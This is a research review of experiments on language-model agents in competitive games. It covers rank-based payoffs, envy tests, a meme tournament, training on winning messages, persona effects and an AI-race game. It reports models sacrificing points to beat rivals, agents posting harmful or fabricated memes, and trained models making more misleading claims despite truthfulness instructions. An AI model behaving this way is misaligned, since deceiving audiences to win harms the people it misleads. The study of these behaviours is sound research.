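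Sailors face the same problem. Rtischev explains that the crew of a boat that is behind may take a different course from the leader's even if they expect that course to be slower. The economists Aron and Lazear applied this to firms. In their model, a firm that is losing in one market turns to a risky substitute product, and the leader follows it.

Evidence from people is mixed in a way that fits this example. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) reviews several studies. Vandegrift and Brown found, with qualifications, that less able players were more likely to choose high-risk strategies. Taylor found the reverse among mutual fund managers facing a mid-term review, where those in the lead took more risk than those behind. Nieken and Sliwka found a more complicated relationship when the players' luck was correlated. That also makes sense, because if both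 players' gambles succeed or fail together, the leader can fully protect the lead by copying the rival.

Among fund managers, too, rank-dependent pay is hard to separate from a display of rank. Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) describe investment banks and funds that take excessive risks to get onto year-end lists of top performers. A place on such a list is worth money because bonuses depend partly on relative performance and investors move their money toward funds that have outperformed others (Eriksen and Kvaloy, 2012).

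*Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (Schwerter, 2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of seeing others' results. Schwerter set a peer's earnings in advance and showed them to the participants, who took more risk when those earnings were higher. An agent might likewise react to a leaderboard that doesn't affect its payoff, so a change in behaviour after an experimenter adds one doesn't prove that the agent is pursuing a prize.

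### What happens to cooperation

When two players compete and only their rank counts, taking 10 points from the rival is worth as much as earning 10, and an equal gain for both is worth nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a player paid by rank has no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, since both are ties. Defecting against a cooperator wins by 5 points to 0. Paying by rank therefore removes the shared interest that made the game mixed-motive and makes it zero-sum.

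Repeating the game doesn't restore that interest. Constant defection, which was close to GPT-5 Nano's style in Affonso's games, scores a poor 14 points over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, but tit-for-tat scores only 9, so the defector still ranks higher.

Rank-based payoffs also change the public goods game. A contributed unit returns the same amount to every player, so the giver loses one unit relative to each of the others, whatever the multiplier. With four players and a multiplier of 8, the giver gains 1 and each of the others gains 2.

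In larger groups, lowering a rival's score usually helps a player less than raising their own by the same amount. Earning 10 points improves a player's position against everyone, while removing 10 from one rival improves it only against that rival, and also helps the other competitors without any effort on their part. Players can also benefit from alliances, because two who cooperate can both pull ahead of a third. If everyone but the last-place player gets a prize, the two allies have no reason to compete with each other.

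Competition between teams can have a similar effect. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) reports a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which agents belonged to groups. For Qwen3 and Phi4, one-shot cooperation was highest when the design combined repeated meetings with competition between groups. This suggests that a rival group can encourage cooperation within a team, though the design changed both how agents interacted and how they were rewarded.

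### Giving up points to get ahead

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, looked for signs of envy in eight models. A model chose one of four ways to give points to itself and another model. The game had three versions. The table lists the choosing model's points first.

| Option | Constant gap | Increasing gap | Decreasing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 and 7 (2 behind) | 5 and 7 (2 behind) | 5 and 9 (4 behind) |
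| B | 4 and 2 (2 ahead) | 4 and 1 (3 ahead) | 4 and 1 (3 ahead) |
| C | 1 and −1 (2 ahead) | 2 and −2 (4 ahead) | 1 and −2 (3 ahead) |
| D | −3 and −5 (2 ahead) | −1 and −6 (5 ahead) | −3 and −4 (1 ahead) |

Option A always earns the model the most points but leaves it behind. Option B earns one point less and puts it ahead. Options beyond B give a larger lead only in the increasing-gap version. In the numbers Ramamoorthy and colleagues printed for that version, the lead grows as the model's own points fall, although they describe the two as rising together.

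After a model made its first choice, Ramamoorthy and colleagues told it that it was ahead or behind, by a small or large margin, and let it choose again. In a third prompt, they gave it an assumed choice by the other model and allowed one more change. The four standings and four possible rival choices make 16 cases. They ran each case for 56 pairings of models, for a total of 896 conversations per version.

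Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B at every turn in the constant-gap version, and Mistral Small 3.2 also chose it reliably. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call Mistral consistently cooperative, but that label is doubtful because A gives both models more points. A model that chooses B gets one point less than it would with A, and the other model gets five less. Claude and GPT-5 mini gave up that point to finish ahead. Claude's explanation for choosing B cited its "competitive edge" as well as the points both models would gain, and GPT-5 mini's explanation for rejecting A was that it would be "worse off comparatively".

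Larger sacrifices are harder to interpret. In one constant-gap conversation, Qwen3-30B switched from A to C after an aggressive choice by its rival. It lost four points by switching and gained a two-point lead, but B would have given it the same lead for a loss of one point. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call this spite. DeepSeek's choice of D in a decreasing-gap conversation looks more like a mistake. Its explanation was that −3 points for itself and −4 for the other model would leave the other model one point ahead. In fact DeepSeek would have been ahead, and B would have given it more points and a larger lead.

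Llama 4 Maverick was the most aggressive of the eight. In the increasing-gap version, it shifted toward options that reduced both its rival's points and its own. Those options also widened its lead, so its choices are consistent with playing for a larger margin as well as for first place.

The study varied the points on offer and the standings shown to models, but not the prize, so it mostly tests whether models care about rank itself. However, the prompt described a 100-point evaluation, and Claude wrote about a "competitive evaluation", so a model could reasonably have guessed that finishing ahead would count. Each game had only two models, and the rival's move was hypothetical.

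Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave the models questionnaires about envy. On one, average ratings ran from 4.73 to 6.73 out of 7 for statements such as finding it hard to bear that another model is more intelligent. These answers are weak evidence about behaviour because the wording of the statements strongly suggests the emotion. The answers were also inconsistent across questionnaires. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave some of the most hostile answers on that one and was the most modest model on another.

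### Ten agents and a leaderboard

In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), agents post internet memes to earn karma, a score based on votes. Each round, an agent reads about a news event, chooses a meme and picks an online community to post it in. Some memes are harmful, for example because they dehumanise a group or present a fabricated claim as fact. The prompt warns that edgy or offensive memes have a 30 percent chance of removal, which carries a penalty.

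Harmful memes resemble the gamble in the earlier example. A harmful meme that stays up typically earns somewhat more than a funny one, but removals lower the average so much that the best harmful meme was worth 2,854 karma, compared with 5,425 for the best funny one. The harmful meme might still be a good bet in a single round with a prize only for first place. Over many rounds, its lower average should leave an agent behind. The agents were also playing for karma rather than rank.

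Ten models competed in a tournament and all reacted to the same event in each round. Their prompts included a live leaderboard with every agent's karma and standing. Agents that chose the same community each lost 30 percent of their earnings for the round, and those that chose the same meme lost 15 percent. The last column of the table shows how often each model had picked harmful memes when it played alone under mild conditions.

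| Model | Final karma | Harmful picks, tournament | Harmful picks, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 74,309 | 21.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71,752 | 21.7% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68,781 | 23.3% | 29.6% |
| Mistral Large | 54,465 | 50.0% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53,231 | 29.2% | 26.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 52,913 | 29.2% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51,886 | 62.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50,827 | 45.8% | 37.5% |
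| Gemma 3 12B | 39,939 | 87.5% | 78.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32,465 | 91.7% | 72.4% |

The three agents with the fewest harmful picks took the top three places, and the two with the most took the bottom two. Sakib and colleagues estimated that nine of the ten agents would have earned more karma if each harmful pick had earned that agent's average for a funny meme. Gemma 3 27B would have earned 25,048 more karma, which is over three-quarters of its final total.

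Harmful picks were therefore a poor way to earn karma, but it is unclear whether the leaderboard encouraged them, because Sakib and colleagues didn't run the same tournament without one. Six models picked harmful memes more often in the tournament than when playing alone, and four picked them less often. The average rate rose only from 43 to 46 percent. The tournament also introduced penalties for overlapping choices, which could have caused some or all of that small increase.

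Sakib and colleagues compared agents above and below the middle of the leaderboard and found that they picked harmful memes at almost the same rate, 37.2 and 37.8 percent. If these figures are right, an agent's standing made little difference. But both rates are well below the tournament average of 46 percent, so the two groups can't cover all the picks in that average. Agents chose harmful memes 63.3 percent of the time after a removal and 34.5 percent otherwise. Sakib and colleagues conclude that removal doesn't deter agents, but at least part of the gap arises because agents that post more harmful memes also have more of them removed.

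A separate experiment gives more evidence about incentives. It tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B one agent at a time, on the same 33 events under different instructions. Telling them to maximise karma aggressively didn't raise the rate of harmful picks. A rule that eliminated agents for missing a karma threshold raised the rate from 29.6 to 38.8 percent, even when it was worded calmly. The uncertainty range for that increase was 1 to 17 percentage points. The rule changed the payoff but didn't tie it to rank, since any number of agents could have met the threshold.

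### Training on the winner

In the experiments described so far, researchers changed the agent's prompt. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained the model itself on messages that had beaten a rival. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and three tasks: selling products, campaigning for candidates and writing social media posts about news events.

For each product, candidate or event, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini played twenty audience members with different personas, who said which message they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's choice and discarded the other message. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou tested the trained models on new products, candidates and events, using GPT-4o to look for false or misleading claims.

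The table gives results for the version with comments. The gain is how far, in percentage points, the trained model exceeded an even split against the same model before training.

| Task and model | Gain over an even split | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
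| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not specify a material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article gave the toll as at least 78.

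The results only partly support the trade of honesty for success that the paper's title suggests. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading, while its win rate hardly changed. In the simpler version of the training, its rate of misrepresentation rose by 57 percent, from 0.91 to 1.43 percent of pitches, and its win rate rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. The success seems real, at least in sales, where people preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

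Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to a rank-dependent payoff, because only the winning message counted and the margin made no difference. It resembles Dekel and Scotchmer's population with groups of two, in which whatever wins more than half the time spreads. But El and Zou's main comparison is between trained and untrained models, which doesn't separate the effect of beating a rival from the effect of pleasing an audience. Customers may like a silicone case whether or not they have seen another pitch. El and Zou could have separated the two effects by training a third set of models on messages that audiences rated highly one at a time.

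### Changing only the prize

No published experiment appears to change only the prize structure for language models, though some come close. Sakib and colleagues kept the events fixed but added an absolute threshold. Huynh and colleagues (2025) multiplied all the payoffs in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by the same factor, which leaves every best response unchanged.

The safe-or-gamble game would be enough for a direct test. Researchers could state the odds in the prompt and tell the agent that all its rivals will play safe. They would then vary only the sentence that says whether the agent is paid by the point, for first place only, or for any place but last. An agent that maximizes its average pay should gamble only when first place alone is paid and it has at least two rivals.

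An agent that always plays safe would get most of these conditions right by accident, so the informative conditions are those with three or four players and a single prize. The other conditions would help identify an agent that gambles whenever a prompt mentions winning, because it would also gamble against a single rival or when it only needs to avoid last place, and do worse as a result in both cases. Researchers could add a leaderboard from earlier, unrelated games to half of the prompts. The leaderboard has no bearing on the best move, so any difference in play between the two halves would be an effect of seeing one's rank.

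## Assigned personas

Researchers can also change how the prompt describes the player without changing the payoffs. For example, two agents might receive the same rules, payoffs and history, but one prompt says "You are cooperative" and the other says "You are selfish". An agent that only maximises its payoff has no reason to play differently under the two prompts.

### What counts as a persona

A persona such as "You are selfish" describes a player without changing the game, and the agent has to work out what a selfish player would want. An instruction about the goal tells the agent what to maximise. In the collective-risk game, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped paying at zero risk once the prompt stated that only its own cash mattered.

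A persona differs from a role that carries its own payoffs. A hider and a seeker have different best moves, as does a player whose hidden role requires lying. An agent that plays differently in a new role may therefore just be responding to its new incentives. A persona also differs from a label, which identifies what kind of agent is playing, such as which company's model it runs on, without describing a character or an attitude.

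Most personas in these games describe an attitude to risk, a cooperative or selfish character, or an occupation. Attitudes to risk are often graded, as in an experiment on an AI development race that used six levels. Occupations are harder to control, since a word like "industrialist" suggests aims and opinions that aren't in the prompt. Researchers also assign group and model identities, which are labels rather than personas but help to show whether belonging to a group is enough to change play.

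### Industrialists and activists

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tests occupational personas in a one-round game about environmental policy. An industrialist chooses between polluting and clean production, a government decides whether to regulate, an activist decides whether to campaign, and a citizen buys either cheap or green products. All four agents run on the same model and choose without seeing one another's choices.

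The game has 53 scenarios. In 41 of them, all four players choosing the green option is an equilibrium, and all four choosing the other option is not. In one of these, a carbon tax makes clean production four times as profitable as polluting. The remaining 12 scenarios, named after the tragedy of the commons, reverse this. In a debt crisis, for example, the industrialist earns between 9.5 and 15 points by polluting and between −0.5 and 3 by producing cleanly, so clean production is a dominated action. Agents that maximise their own payoffs, and expect the others to do the same, should all choose the green option in the 41 green scenarios and the other option in the 12 tragedy scenarios.

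Manoranjan and Gaikwad varied whether agents received a persona and whether the prompt listed all the payoffs. Without the payoffs, agents had to infer their incentives from the story. In each condition, each model played every scenario five times, for a total of 205 green games and 60 tragedy games. The table shows how often the four agents' choices formed an equilibrium.

| Scenarios and model | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs shown | No persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs shown |
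|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | 97.6% | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| Green, Qwen2.5 32B | 89.3% | 74.6% | 96.1% | 16.6% |
| Green, Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 99.5% | 97.6% | 93.2% |
| Green, Mistral 7B | 100% | 90.2% | 98.0% | 50.2% |
| Tragedy, Qwen2.5 7B | 6.7% | 0% | 6.7% | 65.0% |
| Tragedy, Qwen2.5 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Tragedy, Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tragedy, Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

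Only the Qwen models reached equilibrium in the tragedy scenarios, and they did so often only when given a payoff table and no persona. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas suppress payoff-based behaviour.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personas, because the prompt without a persona added an instruction to choose a best response to the others' expected actions and mentioned Nash equilibrium by name. Each of the four persona descriptions also ends with a reason to go green: scandals could bring harsh regulation, inaction risks future crises, silence loses momentum, and green products lead to cleaner communities. An industrialist whose persona mentioned only shareholders might have behaved differently.

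The zeros also understate how much agents with personas responded to payoffs. With payoffs hidden, all four Llama agents chose the green option in 27 of the 60 tragedy games, and all four Mistral agents did so in 35. When the payoffs were shown, neither model had a game in which all four agents chose green. In one published explanation, a Qwen industrialist with a persona chose to pollute and cited its payoffs of 15 and 14. The group still misses the equilibrium if one activist insists on campaigning. Even if each of the four agents independently made the equilibrium choice 80 percent of the time, the whole group would reach it in only 41 percent of games. Success rates for each role would show much better which personas kept agents from following the payoffs.

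With a payoff table and no persona, Qwen2.5 32B reached equilibrium in 90 percent of tragedy games but only 17 percent of green ones. An agent that follows its payoffs should do well in both, so this looks more like a habit of choosing the selfish-looking option whenever a prompt mentions a strategic game. Llama's results suggest the opposite habit, since a group that always went green would reach equilibrium in every green game and no tragedy games. Over all 265 games with visible payoffs, Qwen reached equilibrium 58 percent of the time with personas and 33 percent without them.

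Manoranjan and Gaikwad also tried seven wordings of the personas and found an average of 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes per scenario. Repeated runs of a single wording can also produce different outcomes, so isolating the effect of wording requires comparing this figure with the number of outcomes from such runs. The statistical test they report compares the models with one another instead.

### Cooperative and selfish agents

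A one-sentence persona avoids some of these problems because it contains no information about the game. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, gave each agent either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish" in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Pairs of agents running on the same model played in five languages and at ten stake sizes. The agents took the role of suspects under interrogation who wanted to keep their penalties low. The baseline penalties were 0, 2, 6 and 10. The other versions multiplied all four by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000, which doesn't change the best responses.

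The table gives the cooperation rate of the "cooperative" agents minus that of the "selfish" ones, in percentage points. A negative number means the "selfish" agents cooperated more.

| Model | No penalty above 1 | Larger penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |
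| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +57.7 | +68.0 |

Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite cooperated more as a "cooperative" agent than as a "selfish" one at every size of stakes. Qwen3-235B did the reverse throughout, cooperating 7 percent of the time as a "cooperative" agent and 80 percent as a "selfish" one. Han and colleagues suggest that the story is ambiguous, because a cooperative suspect might stay loyal to a partner in crime or might cooperate with the police by betraying the partner. Qwen and Grok may have interpreted "cooperative" in the second sense.

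That explanation doesn't work for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose results changed direction abruptly although the story stayed the same. Claude's difference was −23 points with penalties of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and +21 with penalties of 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Gemini's went from −58 to +12 between the same two versions. Models may handle decimals below 1 differently, or the fixed wording of the persona may have more influence when the numbers are small. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that a "selfish" persona could reduce cooperation in a test at one size of stakes and increase it in a test of the same model in smaller units.

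### Model names and colours

Labels can change how agents play even when they don't describe a character. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five families of open models played games with a shared goal. In each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others. In Leader Election, the group succeeded when one candidate got at least 75 percent of the votes. In Exclusion, a two-thirds vote removed an agent, and the group had to shrink to the size of its smallest model family. Agents gained nothing by favouring their own family, and there was no penalty for being removed.

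In some runs, agents saw labels giving each agent's model family. In others they saw no labels, or labels that the researchers had shuffled so that all were false. Del Giudice and colleagues tracked how often an agent's next vote matched a vote that another agent had just sent it, and looked for clusters of agents that followed one another. They scored how well the clusters matched the labels, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. The ranges cover all three group sizes, with model families of equal and unequal size.

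| Labels on display | Clusters compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True | True families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled | Displayed labels | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Shuffled | True families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

Shuffling the labels is a strong control for agents recognising the writing style of their own model family. If they had, the clusters would have followed the true families. Using colours as labels also ruled out the possibility that the models were acting on opinions about particular companies. When groups of twelve with equal-sized families played Exclusion, clusters matched the shuffled colours with a score of 0.75 and the true families with a score of −0.01.

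The divisions hurt the groups' performance. Across the games, groups with true labels took an average of 30 percent more rounds and wrote 55 percent more text, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 percent. The effect on success grew with group size. In Exclusion, labels lowered the success rate by 11 percent in groups of nine and by 39 percent in groups of twelve. Groups also answered difficult science questions from GPQA-Diamond, with the elected leader's answer counting for the group. Labels lowered the success rate there by 9 percent in groups of nine and by 11 percent in groups of twelve.

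The agents had trouble coordinating, as Maini and colleagues' number-guessing groups did. Del Giudice and colleagues describe this as a loss of cooperation, but no agent in these games had to give anything up to help the group. The labels may have served as focal points. An agent with no reason to prefer any candidate might choose one with its own label, which would work well if all the agents had the same label but would split the vote if there were several.

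### Checking a risk persona before using it

In the experiments described so far, researchers assigned a persona and then observed the game. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) first tested how their personas affected agents playing alone. The agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, searched for food at one of nine locations. Food was worth 1 point at location 1, 4 points at location 2, and so on up to 81 points at location 9. Higher locations were also closer to a predator, and an agent that was attacked lost 10 points and that round's food. Agents had to learn the chance of attack from experience, and one of the two predators was more dangerous than the other.

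Okada and colleagues tested eight descriptions of attitudes to risk, with 50 agents each, and kept three for the main experiment. The table shows how agents and people did in the second half of 120 rounds alone.

| Player | Average location | Points per round | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.9 | 11.4 | 33% |
| No persona | 4.3 | 11.6 | 24% |
| "Averse" persona | 3.1 | 7.7 | 15% |
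| "Neutral" persona | 4.5 | 12.1 | 27% |
| "Risky" persona | 7.2 | 14.7 | 58% |

The personas produced three distinct levels of risk-taking, but not all of them had the effect their wording suggests. Agents given the "averse" persona played the safest and earned the least. Yet that persona describes someone who believes that the best choice has the highest average payoff and who weighs gains and losses evenly. A researcher who relied on this wording would have expected the agents to be neutral towards risk and to earn the most.

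Two descriptions that explicitly called for caution had a more extreme effect. One only instructed agents to "lean toward the safer option", yet all 50 agents chose location 1 in every round, giving up almost all the available points. Okada and colleagues dropped both descriptions. If they had not checked the descriptions first, they might have paired these agents with bolder ones and mistaken their failure to move for a finding about compromise.

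### Simulated preferences or obedience?

Researchers disagree about what such effects mean. Some think a persona gives the model a set of preferences to simulate, so agents with suitable personas can stand in for people. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which a demographic backstory made a model's answers resemble those of people in that group. Designers of policy simulations often make the same assumption when they assign agents the roles of ministers or consumers. Others think the agent is obeying an instruction, so "You are risk-averse" means little more than "choose the option that looks safe".

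An agent that simulates a risk-averse preference may respond differently to changes in a sure payment than one that only obeys an instruction to play safe. A risk-averse person still accepts a gamble if the alternative is poor enough. If a persona makes the agent simulate this preference, it should lower the agent's certainty equivalent for the gamble, but the agent should still gamble when the sure payment is below that amount. The same persona should also predict the agent's choices in other games, such as lotteries and poker. An agent that is only obeying an instruction may keep choosing the safe option however small the payment is.

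If agents are obeying their personas, the effect should also depend on wording. Researchers could test this by changing the story so that "cooperative" clearly refers to the other player, swapping the names of the options while keeping their payoffs, or adding an instruction that conflicts with the persona. In one of their seven wordings, Manoranjan and Gaikwad told agents to maximise their payoff and use the persona only for style. An obedient agent should then maximise its payoff, but the published counts combine this wording with the other six, so readers cannot check whether agents did.

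The existing evidence fits obedience better than stable preferences, though not completely. The agents that never left location 1 followed a rule regardless of the consequences. Stable preferences also don't explain why a "selfish" persona made Claude Haiku 4.5 more cooperative when the penalties were below 1. But in Okada and colleagues' test, agents with each of the other six descriptions went further when they faced the less dangerous predator, so they were weighing risk against reward, even if the persona changed how much weight they gave each.

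Agents that stand in for people must also match them in ways the persona doesn't specify. Okada and colleagues tested this by pairing agents for another 60 rounds and comparing them with 764 people who had played the same game. Each pair went to the midpoint of its two choices, rounded up, and both players received the same points. Like people, agents moved towards their partners. But the more cautious agent in a pair moved further, by about 0.7 locations compared with 0.4 for the bolder one, while among people the bolder partner moved further, by about 0.5 compared with 0.3 for the more cautious one. People also adjusted to their partner's latest move, but agents showed no detectable response to it.

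The players also divided credit and blame after each round. When an attack followed, people who had made the safer choice took an average of 30 percent of the blame, while agents who had done so took 43 percent. The agents chose an even split in 74 percent of all their answers. These personas therefore reproduced the range of human risk-taking and the general tendency to compromise, but not the way people reach a compromise. The comparison covers only one model, from 2024, and a newer one might do better.

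### A neutral sentence as a control

A persona also makes the prompt longer and, whatever attitude it describes, may draw attention to risk or to the other player. Comparing it with a prompt that has no persona mixes these effects with the effect of the attitude. A neutral sentence of the same length, such as "You are one of the players in this game and make a choice in each round," separates them. The difference between no sentence and the neutral one shows the effect of extra text, and the difference between the neutral sentence and the persona shows the effect of the description. Testing several neutral wordings would be safer than testing one, since any single wording might influence the agent's choices.

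Comparing two opposite personas keeps prompt length similar but provides no baseline. Han and colleagues had no neutral condition, so Qwen3-235B's cooperation rates of 7 and 80 percent could mean that the "cooperative" persona greatly reduced cooperation, that the "selfish" persona greatly increased it, or both.

Okada and colleagues came closer to a suitable control. Agents with no persona chose location 4.3 on average, and those whose persona expressed no strong intention either way chose 4.5. Adding a description therefore changed little, at least for this model, although the "neutral" persona still mentioned risk and safety. For labels, a suitable control would give every agent a different colour. This would add as much text as Del Giudice and colleagues' labels without creating groups, so it would show whether extra text alone slows agents down.

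### Different personas at one table

When agents in the same game have different personas, each persona can change how its own agent plays, and the moves other agents see may change their best responses. For example, an agent with a "cooperative" persona may defect because its partner, which has a "selfish" persona, defected. To separate the two effects, researchers have to vary an agent's own persona and its partners' personas independently.

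Han and colleagues tested all four pairings of the two personas and never told agents which persona their partner had. A partner's persona could therefore affect an agent only from the second round on, through the partner's moves. In all five models they analysed for this, an agent's next choice depended more on its own previous move than on its partner's. A partner's persona can have little influence on agents that mostly repeat their own moves.

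The rules of the game can also make a mixed group look more cooperative than its players are. In Okada and colleagues' game, pairs with one "risky" and one "averse" agent earned 15.9 points per player per round, about the same as the 15.7 for two "risky" agents, and were attacked in 42 percent of rounds, compared with 56 percent for the "risky" pairs. The "averse" agents had earned only 7.7 points alone. But the game always sends a pair to the midpoint of its two choices. If both agents had repeated their solo choices, that midpoint would have averaged about 5.2, well away from both extremes. The pairs' actual average was 5.9, partly because the game rounded midpoints up. Much of the benefit thus came from averaging two opposite habits, which doesn't require either agent to understand the other.

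With more than two players, it is harder to tell which persona caused an outcome. Manoranjan and Gaikwad gave personas to all four agents or to none, so any agent's persona could have caused a failure to reach equilibrium. They could have added one persona at a time, or tested all 16 combinations of agents with and without personas. Giving three of six agents a different persona lets researchers compare what the two halves earn against the same opponents, whereas six identical agents must earn the same on average.

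## Number, rank and persona together in an AI development race

In August 2026, researchers published an exploratory study of group size, rank and persona in one game. Language-model agents run companies racing to develop AI. In each round, a company either works safely or takes a faster route that may later make it lose everything. The researchers varied the number of companies from two to five and the attitude to risk in the agents' prompts, and they recorded who was ahead. They didn't vary the prize, which always went to the company in front, so their results can't show how much of the agents' play was due to it.

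### The rules

The rules come from an experiment with people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each round also earns points:

| Own choice | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
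| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

In any single round, Unsafe earns 1.4 points more than Safe, whatever the rival does. The companies share a market worth 4 points a round in proportion to their speed, and a company that plays Safe loses 1 point. If one company plays Safe and the other Unsafe, their speeds add up to 2.5, so the Safe company gets 4/2.5 − 1 = 0.6.

The same rule extends to larger races, as *To regulate or not* (2019) sets out. If *k* of *N* companies play Safe, the round payoffs are

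Safe: 4 / (*k* + 1.5(*N* − *k*)) − 1

Unsafe: 1.5 × 4 / (*k* + 1.5(*N* − *k*)).

A race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20 percent chance of ending. Races therefore last nine rounds on average, and no player knows which round will be the last.

The company with the most steps at the end wins 100 points, and companies that tie for first place share them. But a company in first place can suffer a setback, which wipes out its prize and its round earnings. The chance of a setback is the maximum risk, set at 10, 60 or 90 percent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company played Unsafe. Companies that finish behind face no setback risk and keep their round earnings.

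### One unsafe round

Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 60 percent and the rival always plays Safe. A company that also plays Safe throughout ties for first place. It gets half the prize and 1 point a round, for a total of 59 points.

If it plays Unsafe once, it finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Its round earnings are 8 × 1 + 2.4 = 10.4, and its chance of a setback is 0.6 × 1/9, or about 7 percent. It can therefore expect

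(100 + 10.4) × (1 − 0.067) ≈ 103 points.

The company has already won the prize, so further Unsafe rounds add little, and each one raises the risk of losing it. Playing Unsafe in all nine rounds earns (100 + 21.6) × 0.4, or about 49 points, which is less than playing Safe throughout. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Unsafe rounds out of nine | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
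|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| 1 | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| 3 | 109 | 91 | 79 |
| 6 | 110 | 70 | 47 |
| 9 | 109 | 49 | 12 |

Against a Safe rival, a player should thus play Unsafe exactly once at the two higher risk levels. At 10 percent risk, the player should do so at least once, and further Unsafe rounds make no difference. The first Unsafe round should come by round five, because the race may end at any point after that.

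The expected scores change if the rival retaliates. Suppose the rival starts with Safe and then copies the company's previous move. If the company plays Unsafe in round one and Safe afterwards, the rival plays Unsafe in round two and catches up. Both finish on 9.5 steps, and each can expect about 56 points, slightly less than the 59 from never playing Unsafe. If the company plays Unsafe throughout to protect its lead, it can expect about 47.

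Copying is still a weak deterrent, because the rival always responds a round late. A company that plays Safe for four rounds and Unsafe from the fifth stays half a step ahead until the end. In a nine-round race it can expect about 76 points.

A company can sometimes earn more by losing the race. Against a rival that always plays Unsafe, a company that does the same ties for first place and can expect 68 × (1 − maximum risk) points, or about 7 points when the maximum risk is 90 percent. If it plays Safe once and then Unsafe, it finishes half a step behind, runs no risk and keeps 16.6 points. Fernández Domingos and Han use this to explain why, among four simple strategies, the only equilibrium at a maximum risk of 90 percent is for both players to start Safe and then copy each other.

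A player in this race therefore has to track steps, points and accumulated risk, and think about what the rival will do next.

### Could a model follow the race?

The researchers tested this before interpreting any play. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small downloadable model, 41 questions about the game in several wordings and formats, and collected 685 answers.

| What the question required | Correct answers |
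|---|---|
| Looking up a payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
| Working out the final scores | 53.3% |
| Reconstructing the current state from the history | 37.0% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model could state the rules and read the payoff table, but it usually failed when it had to apply the rules to a race in progress. The calculation that shows why one Unsafe round is attractive requires the skills on which the model scored lowest. Overall accuracy was 75.6 percent when the prompt included the result of a checked calculation and 52.1 percent when it did not.

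Help with arithmetic may also have changed how the model played. The researchers ran 30 races with the normal prompt and 30 with an added card listing how each combination of moves would change the agent's points, progress and risk. Unsafe play rose from 52.0 to 60.8 percent with the card, though the uncertainty ranges overlap, and average earnings hardly changed. The card covered only the current round, in which Unsafe always earns more points, so it may have drawn the model's attention away from the end of the race.

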